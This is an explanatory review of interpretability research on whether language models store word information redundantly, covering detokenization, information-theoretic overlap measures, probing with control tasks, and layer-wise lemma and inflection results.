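# Redundant storage of lexical information in language models

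## What would it mean for a language model to store a word twice?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. To do this well, it needs a lot of information about words, including which forms belong together, what they mean, and how they behave in a sentence. Several parts of the network hold this lexical information. A table gives each fragment of text its first vector, a series of layers combines the fragments of a word, and some recent models also have an n-gram table, which is a separate lookup table for short runs of fragments. Lexical information is redundant when more than one of these parts holds the same information about the same word.

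Whether a model stores a word twice matters in practice, because an engineer who tries to correct or delete something the model has learned will fail if a second part of the network can still supply it. But a researcher who finds a word's meaning in twenty layers may be seeing a single stored entry that the network passes from layer to layer.

### One word on its way through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, has a single token for "poor", but it can also process the word as "po" followed by "or". Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split common English words this way to study how the model recombines the pieces.

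The model first looks up each token in the embedding table, which has one row of 4,096 learned numbers per token. It places the row for "po" at one position and the row for "or" at the next. At this stage, nothing at the position of "or" indicates that "po" came before it. Each vector is the start of a residual stream, the running vector at a position, to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and it does no processing of its own.

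Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one position's stream to another's. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. In Llama 2 7B, Busigin and Pinter traced the joining of word pieces mainly to Layer 1, which is the second layer because numbering starts at zero. Attention there carries a weak signal specific to "po" to the position of "or", and the feed-forward part combines that signal with the vector for "or".

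By Layer 30, the vector at the second position closely resembles the one the model produces for the undivided token "poor". Their cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way and has a maximum of 1, is 0.91. The process can fail, as with "err" plus "or", which reaches only 0.48 against the undivided "error". The model's most likely next token also matched its prediction for the whole word less often when similarity was low, falling from 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest similarity to 24% in the lowest fifth. The model's last component, the unembedding matrix, produces these predictions by turning the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

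Only the model's weights persist from one text to the next: the embedding table, the matrices inside the attention heads and feed-forward parts, and the unembedding matrix. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every text. The residual stream and the outputs of the layers are activity, which the model computes anew for each text and which is gone when the run ends. Strictly speaking, then, a model can store a word only in its weights. Finding "poor" in the residual stream at Layer 30 shows that the word is present in the model's activity, but doesn't show which weights put it there.

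### What there is to know about a word

"Walk", "walks" and "walked" share a core meaning and a dictionary form, or lemma, but differ in inflection. "Walked" also shares its past tense with "jumped", which has a different meaning. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) used words like these to ask whether models group words by meaning or by grammar. They looked for both in 25 models using probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property in a model's activity.

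Grammatical class is a different sort of item. "Walk" is a noun in "a long walk" and a verb in "they walk home", but the model looks up the same row of the embedding table both times. That row can record that "walk" has two uses, but not which one applies, because that depends on the neighboring words, which the model takes into account only in its layers. A claim that a model stores a word twice therefore has to specify which item is stored twice, since a model might store the lemma in two places and the tense in one.

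Even the embedding table often has more than one row for the same word. Most tokenizers keep one entry that begins with a space and another that does not, and they treat "The", "the" and "THE" as unrelated. According to *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026), one word can appear in as many as six forms, which divides the training signal for that word among them. Counting entries exaggerates the duplication, though, because entries with the same letters may not represent the same word. For example, "he" with a space in front is the pronoun, but "he" without the space may be a piece of "breathe". *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) manually checked 100 such pairs and found closely similar meanings in 53% of them.

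### Carried copies, stored duplicates, backups and distributed codes

Suppose a probe can tell at Layer 10 that the current token is "or". The embedding table supplied that fact at the outset, and Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever enters the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The probe has found a *carried copy*: information still present because the stream passed it along. No weights had to store it a second time. (The experiments of Elhage and colleagues used toy models with attention only and at most two layers, but the additive stream is part of the general design.)

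A *stored duplicate* is the same knowledge in the weights of two components, either of which could supply it. The word "table" may be an example in Llama 2 7B, which has a row for it in the input embedding matrix and early layers whose weights can produce a similar vector from "ta" and "ble". In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), whose experiments included Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward outputs matched the whole word's input vector in at least one layer 70% of the time. This is a duplicate only if those layers hold something specific to "table", rather than a general rule for joining pieces. Busigin and Pinter have some evidence against a simple lookup. When they gradually raised the Layer 1 feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength, the similarity to the whole word rose smoothly.

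A *backup* is a component that compensates for another when the other is removed. The best-known examples are attention heads that become active only when the heads that normally do a job are disabled. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, cite these heads as forerunners of their own result, which concerns facts and not words. They used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the correct answer is "German". For each fact, they searched for a minimal set of layers that must process the name for the model to answer correctly, then searched again with deeper layers allowed. They found a different set that also worked for 80.1% of the facts they tested in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B. A backup is not necessarily a stored duplicate, because it may have no knowledge of its own and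 only use a carried copy that the removed component would have used.

A *distributed code* spreads information across many units, so no single unit holds it. Busigin and Pinter's work on Layer 1 offers a possible example. They used activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another. They copied activity from a run in which the pieces joined well, such as "po" plus "or", into one in which they joined badly, such as "err" plus "or", and measured how far the result moved toward the well-joined word. Patching one head closed 17% of the gap, and patching two others together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, well above the sum of 24%, so part of the effect appeared only when the heads were patched together. These percentages measure effects on the result, not amounts of information, so they are suggestive at best. They do show how testing one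 head at a time can mislead. If removing one unit has little effect, a researcher may infer that there is a spare copy when the information was actually spread across several units.

### A measure of overlap, and three small cases

Information theory offers a way to put a number on overlap. Let W be an item of lexical information, such as a word's tense, and let A and B be the activity in two places in the network. The entropy H(W) is the uncertainty about W, in bits: one bit for two equally likely options, two bits for four. The mutual information I(W;A) = H(W) − H(W|A) is the amount by which knowledge of A reduces that uncertainty. The overlap between A and B is then

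I(W;A) + I(W;B) − I(W;A,B)

where the last term is the information that A and B provide jointly. If the separate amounts add up to more than the joint amount, the sum has counted something twice.

Suppose a miniature language has four equally likely words: "walk", "walked", "jump" and "jumped". Let W be the tense alone, which is one bit, and let two layers both store it. Each layer provides one bit about W, and the two together also provide only one, because they store the same bit. The overlap is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

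Now let W be the whole word, which carries two bits. One layer separates "walk" from "jump" and the other separates past from present. Each provides one bit and together they provide two, so the overlap is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

The overlap can also be negative. Let W be the tense again, and let A be the outcome of a fair coin toss unrelated to the text. B is 1 if the word is past and the coin shows tails, or if the word is present and the coin shows heads; otherwise B is 0. Neither A nor B alone gives any information about the tense, since B is 1 half the time for either tense. Together they determine it, so the overlap is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Information available only from the combination is called synergy.

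| What the two layers hold | I(W;A) | I(W;B) | I(W;A,B) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Different bits of a two-bit word | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One bit, revealed only jointly | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, applied the same comparison to BERT, an older model from Google. They split the 768-number vectors from its fourth layer into halves and estimated how much information each half contained about a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence, which is a measure of syntax rather than word knowledge. The estimates were 2.2 nats for the first half (a nat is about 1.44 bits), 2.6 for the second, and 2.7 for the whole vector. The estimated overlap is therefore 2.1 nats, almost all of the information in the first half. The neural network used for these estimates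 gives lower bounds, so if it underestimated the information in the whole vector, the true overlap is smaller.

### Redundancy minus synergy

Two layers can share information even when their overlap is zero. In the four-word example, both layers could hold the tense, while the choice between "walk" and "jump" could be recovered only by combining them, as in the coin trick. Each layer then provides one bit and the pair provides two, so the overlap is zero even though the tense is stored twice. All three terms have the same values as when the layers held different bits, so no formula built from those three numbers alone can distinguish the two cases.

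Partial information decomposition tries to separate what the measure lumps together. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced it. They divide the joint information into a redundant part R, parts U and V that are unique to A and to B, and a synergistic part S:

- I(W;A) = R + U
- I(W;B) = R + V
- I(W;A,B) = R + U + V + S

Substituting these into the overlap formula leaves R − S. A positive result guarantees some redundancy and a negative one some synergy, while zero may mean that neither is present or that they cancel out. (Williams and Beer discuss the measure under the name interaction information and with the opposite sign, so in their paper a negative value points to redundancy.)

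The method has three equations and four unknowns, so it needs a separate definition of redundancy, and nobody has found one that satisfies everyone. Williams and Beer proposed taking, for each possible outcome, the smaller of the amounts of information that A and B provide about it, and then averaging. This definition compares only the amounts, not their content. If one layer holds "walk or jump" and the other holds the tense, each provides one bit about every word, so the definition reports a full bit of redundancy even though the layers have nothing in common. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 versions of the method and find no consensus on which is best. Several properties that researchers want from a redundancy measure contradict one another.

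The number of terms is a further obstacle. Williams and Beer note that nine variables already give more than 5 × 10²², so work on language models analyzes variables in pairs. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) did this for attention heads in models including Gemma 3 4B, and found mostly redundant interactions in early and late layers and mostly synergistic ones in the middle. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains that this approach uses the size of each head's output at each token as its raw data. The output sizes of two heads can rise and fall together without the heads encoding the same word, so the finding has little direct bearing on lexical information.

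### Why later layers add no information about the input

Suppose that everyone agreed on how to measure redundancy. For comparing layers, the measure would still be close to useless.

Let A be the full state of an ordinary transformer after Layer 5, meaning the residual stream at every position, and let B be the full state after Layer 20. The model computes B from A with fixed weights, without any further input from the text. By the data-processing inequality, B therefore cannot contain any information about the word that is not already in A, so I(W;A,B) equals I(W;A). The formula then gives an overlap of I(W;B), which means that all the information B contains about the word counts as redundant. This result would be the same whether the layers in between contained a complete second dictionary or no word knowledge at all.

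In this theory, a model adds no information when it gets from "po" and "or" to the idea of having little money. The tokens determine the word, so a reader with a dictionary and unlimited time could find its meaning from the embeddings alone. This argument applies only to the full state, across all positions. Information at a single position can grow, as when Layer 1 moves information about "po" to the position of "or".

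Later layers don't lose information either. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assumed that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. They concluded that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the equivalent of that assumption for models of the Llama and GPT type. Under standard conditions on design and training, different texts produce different states with probability one, even when only the vector at the last position is compared. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. Exceptions have to be engineered deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens exactly the same row in the embedding table. Every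 layer's full state therefore identifies the input, so the overlap measure has the same value for any two layers. The measure is more useful within a layer, as in the BERT experiment, because the model does not compute one half of a vector from the other.

The difficulty of extracting the information does change from layer to layer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) attributes the difficulty of reconstructing a text from its final-layer states to the computation required, since only one answer is possible. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) built a theory on the distinction between containing information and making it usable. In Shannon's information theory, an intercepted message in code contains the enemy's plans in full, but it is of little use to anyone who cannot break the code. Xu, Zhao and colleagues instead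 fix a set of permitted readers, such as all linear classifiers, and measure how much the best of them gains from seeing the data. Under that definition, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. For "po" plus "or", a linear classifier at the second position cannot identify the word before Layer 1 but may be able to afterwards. A state can also contain a lot of total information but little usable information, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) attributes to highly nonlinear encoding. A drawback of measuring usable information is that the result depends on the choice of readers as well as on the layer.

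In practice, every estimate depends on a limited reader, whether or not the researcher says so. Pimentel and colleagues compared how much multilingual BERT and fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, revealed about grammatical class in eleven languages. BERT revealed more in only five. For Turkish, its estimated advantage was −4.2%, although the true advantage cannot be negative, because the BERT vector determines the word and hence the fastText vector. They attribute such values to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set, and urge researchers to work on defining ease of extraction.

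Mutual information cannot show whether the weights of two components store the same word, because the weights are the same for every text after training and a constant has zero mutual information with anything. To find out, researchers have to intervene, for example by ablating (removing or silencing) one component and testing whether the other can still supply the word.

A model may also store a copy that it does not use. Tucker and colleagues imagine a vector containing two identical copies of the same grammatical information, where a probe learns from the second copy but the rest of the model depends on the first. A researcher who edits the second copy will see no change in the output and may conclude that the model does not use grammatical information. To avoid this, they hid random parts of the vector while training the probe, which pushes it to draw on every copy. In BERT, these probes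 revealed effects that ordinary ones had missed. It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that a model uses a route, since one that works under intervention may otherwise go unused. Hochman and colleagues say they do not know whether the model uses their alternative sets of layers in a normal run or whether those sets are leftovers from training.

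## At which layers can a word be read from the model's activity?

Every layer of a transformer carries enough information to identify the input text, but a word may be easy to extract at one layer and hard at another. Researchers use probes to measure these differences, and the results often serve as evidence that early layers process words and later layers process meaning. The strength of that evidence depends on what probes can detect.

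### How a probe works

To build a probe for lemmas, a researcher runs sentences through a trained model and saves the vector at each word's position in one layer. The label for each vector is the word's lemma, such as "walk" for "walked". The researcher trains the probe to predict the labels for some of the vectors, then measures its accuracy on the rest. The model's weights stay fixed, and each layer gets a new probe.

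A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, which gives a score for each label, and picks the label with the highest score. Li and Subramani calculate the matrix in a single step:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Each row of X is the vector of one training word. The matching row of Y has a 1 in the column of the correct label and zeros elsewhere. The term λI, with λ = 0.01, keeps the weights small so that the probe depends less on chance patterns in the training words.

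Their non-linear probe is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with 64 units between the input and the scores, which let it respond to combinations of features. In the coin example above, the tense depended on whether two bits matched. No linear probe can recover the tense from those two bits, but a small MLP can.

If a layer's activity identifies the text completely, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, including tasks that the model never performs. A linear probe is less able to do this, but it may miss information that the model encodes non-linearly.

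### Random labels as a check

A probe can also score well by memorizing. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever it receives the vector for "walk". Such a probe identifies the word and returns its usual class, so its success is weak evidence that the model represents grammatical class.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking a probe with a control task, in which each word gets a random label from the 45 grammatical classes in the data and keeps that label wherever it appears. For example, "walk" might be labeled an adverb in every sentence. Because the labels are random, the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

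They tested ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers. On the first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real classes and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its extra capacity barely improved its accuracy on the real classes but let it memorize many more of the random ones. Cutting it to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and left its accuracy on the real classes almost unchanged.

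The check also complicated the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer use a word's identity to predict its class, and that this identity is harder to extract from the second. The control scores fit that explanation. A probe can only reach them by recognizing words, and subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives 71.2% for the first layer and 65.2% for the second.

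*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that a probe with low selectivity may have relied on spurious features. This interpretation assumes that the model's activity does not itself supply the answers to the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned that assumption after its own probing method scored 74.48% on the control task's random labels. The method had the lowest selectivity in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The assumption fails when the probe's target is the word itself, because the control task mostly requires recognizing the word. Low selectivity may then mean only that the word is easy to recognize.

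### Lemma and inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani published the final version of their study in July 2026 at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics. They studied 25 models, ranging from BERT Base, with 110 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B. They used English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection annotated with lemmas and inflections. When a word had several tokens, they probed the vector at the last one.

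These are the linear-probe accuracies for four of the English models, in percent, at five depths from the embeddings to the final layer:

| Model | Property | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | Lemma | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| BERT Base | Inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Lemma | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Inflection | 94.2 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
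| Gemma 2 2B | Lemma | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Inflection | 93.6 | 97.4 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 94.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lemma | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |

A word's inflection can be read at every layer. Its lemma is easiest to read in the early layers and becomes harder to read later, though the size of the decline varies widely. In the bidirectional model DeBERTa-v3-Large, accuracy in reading the lemma fell from 91.4% to 30.9%. Turkish had the steepest average drop of any language, from about 95% to 25%, while accuracy stayed at 60–80% in the later layers for Russian and Chinese.

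Li and Subramani suggest that models keep information about inflection because it constrains which forms can appear, and represent the identity of individual words less strongly as context builds up. Part of the gap may also reflect the difficulty of the task, they note, because a lemma probe has far more labels to choose from than an inflection probe, and rare words account for most of its errors.

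Training has a similar effect to depth. Probes on saved versions of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B from different stages of training could already read inflection with high accuracy in the earliest versions, whereas their accuracy on lemmas was highest early in training and tended to decline afterwards.

The control tasks gave a selectivity of roughly 40–60 points for inflection. For lemmas, the paper describes selectivity as close to zero and concludes that surface correlations explain most of the high accuracy in early layers. In its English tables, however, lemma selectivity is 10 to 18 points for most models beyond the embeddings.

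The low figures can also be read another way. At the embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe scored 86.4% on lemmas and 86.7% on random labels. The probe could evidently recognize individual word forms, which makes a random label as easy to learn as a lemma. Halfway through the layers, it scored 79.6% on lemmas and 65.0% on random labels. Word forms had become harder to recognize, but related forms such as "walk" and "walked" still had enough in common to help the probe predict lemmas.

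On this reading, lemma selectivity measures how well a layer groups the forms of a word. Chinese words hardly inflect, so almost every form is its own lemma, and the lemma task is nearly the control task with different labels. Consistent with this, linear selectivity for Chinese lemmas was almost exactly zero in all six models at every depth. In Russian, where most words have many forms, selectivity reached 22 points in Qwen2.5 7B. German fits this reading less well, since it inflects more than English but had slightly lower selectivity in the same model.

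### The residual stream and the attention outputs

The residual stream accumulates information from successive layers, so a probe on it can't show which layer added the information. Li and Subramani therefore also probed the attention outputs, which are what attention adds to the stream at each layer. In middle layers, lemma accuracy was about 20–40% on the attention outputs and 60–90% on the residual stream. Inflection accuracy on the attention outputs was much higher, at 70–100%, though still lower than on the residual stream.

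Most of the readable word identity in a middle layer does not come from that layer's attention. This is consistent with the residual stream carrying a copy of the word from earlier layers, but the study did not probe the feed-forward outputs separately, so a feed-forward block could be writing the word into the stream again. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the study also averaged the activity of all the heads in a layer, which could blur information held by a single head.

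They then tried changing a word's inflection with steering vectors. To turn a past tense into an "-ing" form, they subtracted the average vector for past-tense words from the average for "-ing" words and added the result to the vector of a word such as "jumped". In most models this changed the predicted category for 98–100% of 1,000 test words. The exception was DeBERTa-v3-Large, where the effect dropped suddenly about three-quarters of the way up the layers.

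However, this prediction came from the linear probe, not the model. The difference between two category averages is close to what a linear probe uses to tell the categories apart, so adding it is almost bound to change the probe's prediction. The experiment shows that inflection lies along a few simple directions in the activity. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they did not measure the effect on the text a model produces, so it is unknown whether "jumped" would have behaved like "jumping" in a sentence.

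### One position, two words

One reason why a word might become harder to read in deeper layers was already visible in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a recurrent design that was common before transformers. In *Putting words in context*, Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019) studied an LSTM with three hidden layers in each reading direction. They trained probes to reconstruct from each layer both the word's original embedding and a vector for its meaning in context. The second vector was the average of the embeddings of substitutes that people had suggested, such as "program" and "series" for one use of "show".

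The cosine similarity between the reconstructed and original embeddings fell from 0.84 in the first layer to 0.74 in the second and 0.64 in the third. The meaning in context was harder to recover, but its similarity changed less across these layers, from 0.61 to 0.60 and 0.58. The network also kept information that the context had made irrelevant. When "share" was a noun in a sentence about company stock, its reconstructed embedding was still close to those of verbs such as "owe" and "discuss".

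Aina and colleagues also probed the states from which the network predicts the next word. There the trend was reversed, and similarity to the next word's embedding rose from 0.25 to 0.29. They concluded that a language model has to represent both the word it has just received and the word it must predict, with the input represented more strongly in lower layers and the prediction in higher ones. In a transformer like Llama, the vector at "poor" must likewise end up predicting what follows, so information about "poor" itself may fade in the later layers.

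The timing of the shift toward prediction depends on the model. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) converted the activity at each layer into next-token guesses and counted how many of the top ten were real English words. In Pythia-160M, the share started very low and leveled off around layer 10 of 13. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, it started high, sank in the middle layers and recovered. In GPT-2, it stayed fairly high through most layers. All three models are small, but they differ enough that no single curve can be assumed to be typical of transformers.

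### Sentences that share words but not meanings

Probes show whether a word is recoverable but don't measure how strongly it shapes the activity as a whole. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested the strength of this influence with sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and a distractor. In one set, the original is "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building," the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle," and the distractor replaces "inside" in the original with "outside."

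At every layer, the test represents each sentence as a single vector, either by averaging over its tokens or by taking the last one. A layer passes if the original and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If it fails, similar wording has outweighed similar meaning. The distractors usually keep the original's word order as well as its words, so some failures may reflect sentence structure.

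The test covered Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, as well as two embedding models, which are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Failures occurred at all depths. With averaged vectors, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers before recovering, and only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably. The embedding models were nearly perfect on sentences that differed in a name, but struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed, as with "inside" and "outside".

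The accuracy of a linear probe for the identity of the input token was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. The influence of wording was strongest at roughly the depth where the probe was least accurate.

The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. A probe can search for a faint direction that identifies a token and ignore everything else, while the distance between two vectors depends on all directions at once, and mostly on those with the largest values. The test is also relative. Wording can win in the middle layers even if its own signal has weakened, provided that the signal for meaning is weak too. Scores on a set of standard tasks support this, since performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also sagged in the middle layers. (Reranking and clustering showed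 no such dip.)

The effect also appears in tools that rely on a model's activity. Rizwan and colleagues took 500 news articles with reference summaries and had a language model write a distractor for each, a text that reused the article's words but was not about its subject. BERTScore, which rates a summary by comparing token vectors, scored the distractor at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases. For BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model assigns to the text, the figure was 20%.

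The other case study concerned model editing, in which an engineer changes a model's weights to replace a fact. The method, AlphaEdit, first removes from each change any part that would affect a chosen set of other inputs. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the test prompts were about facts that the edits should have left alone. The most likely next token had changed for 56.6% of prompts worded like the edit and for 49.3% of prompts worded differently. An answer introduced by the edits was among the 50 most likely tokens in 8.5% of cases for the similarly worded prompts and 4.3% for the others.

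Shared wording made the spillover worse, but nearly half of the predictions changed without it, so most of the damage had some other cause. If two prompts produce similar activity at the edited weights, a change meant for one will also affect the other, so the spillover does not suggest that the model stores a fact twice.

### Do the two studies conflict?

On the face of it, they disagree about the shape of the curve. Li and Subramani describe word identity as weakening with depth, while Rizwan and colleagues found a dip and a partial recovery, and caution against treating depth as a smooth progression from words to meaning. (Nishant Subramani is an author of both papers.)

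Looking at each model separately resolves much of the disagreement. Lemma accuracy does weaken with depth on average, but it recovers in several of the newer models. In the table above, accuracy in Gemma 2 2B falls to 69.4% at the halfway point and then rises to 79.2%. OLMo 2 7B and both sizes of Qwen2.5 have the same dip. BERT, Pythia and GPT-2 decline steadily. Llama 3.1 8B drops by about seven points in the first quarter of its layers, stays roughly level through the middle half, and drops by about seven points again in the last quarter.

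The remaining differences come from what each study measured, since a layer can easily do well on one measure and badly on another. A lemma probe can succeed without distinguishing "walk" from "walked", whereas a token probe has to pick the exact entry from the whole vocabulary. The sentence test doesn't require identifying any word.

Results on word senses depend just as much on the choice of measure. Rizwan and colleagues trained probes to choose among 1,000 senses in Gemma 3 12B and found another dip in the middle layers. But Scott and colleagues found that the two senses of an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B (reviewed in Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*). Information about which word is present also helps a probe choose among 1,000 senses,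 and that information is weakest in the middle layers. It doesn't help distinguish two senses of the same word.

### What the embedding table already holds

A language model's layers start from a word's row in the embedding table. If those rows contained only arbitrary codes, any information about meaning in later layers would have to come from the layers' weights. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested this possibility on RoBERTa-base. They used a standard algorithm to sort the table's 50,265 rows, each a vector of 768 numbers, into 200 clusters of nearby vectors.

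They set aside 74 clusters, most of which held only symbols and word pieces. Some of the rest reflected spelling or grammar, such as words ending in "-ing". They judged that 67 clearly grouped words by meaning, including body parts, family relations, clothing and words about smell. One cluster held names of politicians and another held names of sports teams, so the table also contains some knowledge of the world.

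Because these judgments were their own, Grindrod and Grindrod added a statistical test using people's ratings of thousands of words. They compared each cluster's ratings with those of 100,000 random sets of the same size. Sixty clusters stood out for concreteness, 36 for the age at which people learn the words, 27 for pleasantness, 9 for resemblance between sound and meaning, and 6 for being taboo. Two of the taboo results came from clusters with only one rated word, and they are doubtful about the results for resemblance between sound and meaning. They also caution that a cluster may reflect a property that only correlates with the rating.

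The results are good evidence that the rows are not empty placeholders. Grindrod and Grindrod also claim that language models need a store of word meanings to understand text. Clustering can't establish this, because it shows what the rows contain, not how the model would behave without that information.

Li and Subramani found a related sign that the rows for whole words matter. They tested analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" by adding and subtracting embeddings, and got much better results with the row for the whole word than with an average of the rows for its pieces.

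Some models train separate matrices for embedding and unembedding. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues explain that Pythia does this, while GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix for both. Pythia's weights therefore contain two vectors for every token, one for representing it as input and one for predicting it. These vectors are an obvious place to look for a stored duplicate, although they may not contain the same information about the token.

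### Readable after a layer that has learned nothing

Being able to read a word from a layer's activity is weak evidence that the layer stores it. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors into a recurrent network with random weights. A linear probe on the network's output identified grammatical class with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's trained first layer. On the control task it scored 75.7%, higher than on either trained layer. The random network had learned nothing about English, so any information the probe found about individual words must have come from the input vectors.

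The residual stream makes it even easier for a transformer to carry a copy of a word through its layers. Such a copy accounts for the main pattern in the probing results: a word is most readable near the embeddings, becomes less readable as the layers add other information, and is more readable in the stream than in the attention outputs.

The same pattern could occur in a model that does store words twice. Suppose the feed-forward part of layer 12 had its own entry for "table" and added it to a stream that already contained "table". A probe after layer 12 would find the word with or without this second entry. A word carried forward in the stream should be readable at many layers, but that readability neither establishes nor rules out a stored duplicate.

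A simple carried copy does not explain why some words become more readable with depth. In Russian, a linear probe on Qwen2.5 7B recovered the lemma for 31.5% of words at the embeddings and 96.0% a quarter of the way through the layers. In French, the figure rose from 54.1% to 94.3%. The probe reads only the last token of each word, so for words split into several tokens, the layers in between must have combined the pieces. The probe's accuracy would be the same whether they did so with a general rule or with stored entries for particular words.

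## Which layers turn word pieces into words?

Llama 2 7B's embedding table has no row for "northeastern" or "patrolling". Its tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling". Nobody could guess either word's meaning from these pieces. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) uses these examples to argue that a model must store whole words somewhere outside the embedding table. A general rule for joining pieces can represent that "rolling" came after "pat", but some weights also have to link that combination to guards and night watches. Those weights might all be in one layer, or several layers might each hold either part of the link or a redundant copy of all of it.

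Researchers call the joining of pieces detokenization, and they broadly agree that longer words follow the same steps as "po" plus "or". If a tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", attention in the early layers moves information about the first two pieces to the position of "appiness", and the feed-forward parts of those layers add a vector for the complete word at that position. The pieces are joined at the last one because each position receives information only from earlier positions.

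*From Tokens to Words*, the source of this example, describes the feed-forward step as retrieval from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter instead describe it as a continuous computation. The disagreement matters for redundancy because a layer can duplicate the entry for "unhappiness" only if it holds something specific to that word.

### Where the pieces meet

To separate the roles of attention and the feed-forward part in Llama 2 7B, Busigin and Pinter paired split words that share one piece. In each pair, the model reconstructs one word well and the other badly.

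"Poor" ("po" plus "or") and "error" ("err" plus "or") end in the same piece. The feed-forward part starts from the same "or" in both words, so any difference in the outcome must come from what attention brings over from the first piece. In "folder" ("fo" plus "lder") and "food" ("fo" plus "od"), attention has the same first piece to draw on, yet "folder" reaches a similarity of 0.94 to its undivided form and "food" only 0.51. That difference must come from how the model processes the last piece. There were more than 6,000 pairs with the same last piece and more than 6,000 with the same first piece.

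They then patched one component at a time from the successful word into the failed one. For pairs with the same ending, the attention output of Layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other component. Patches before Layer 1 had no effect. For pairs with the same beginning, the Layer 1 attention output closed only 1%, while the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53%.

Attention at Layer 1 also moves information between separate words, so this result might have had little to do with joining pieces. As a check, the same patch was applied to pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", where it closed 6.2% of the gap, against 50.8% for split words on a comparable measure. The patch also changed the model's predictions for failed splits. The most likely next token matched the prediction for the undivided word 3.5% of the time before the attention patch and 27.6% after it. Using activity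 from an unrelated word raised the match rate only to 3.9%.

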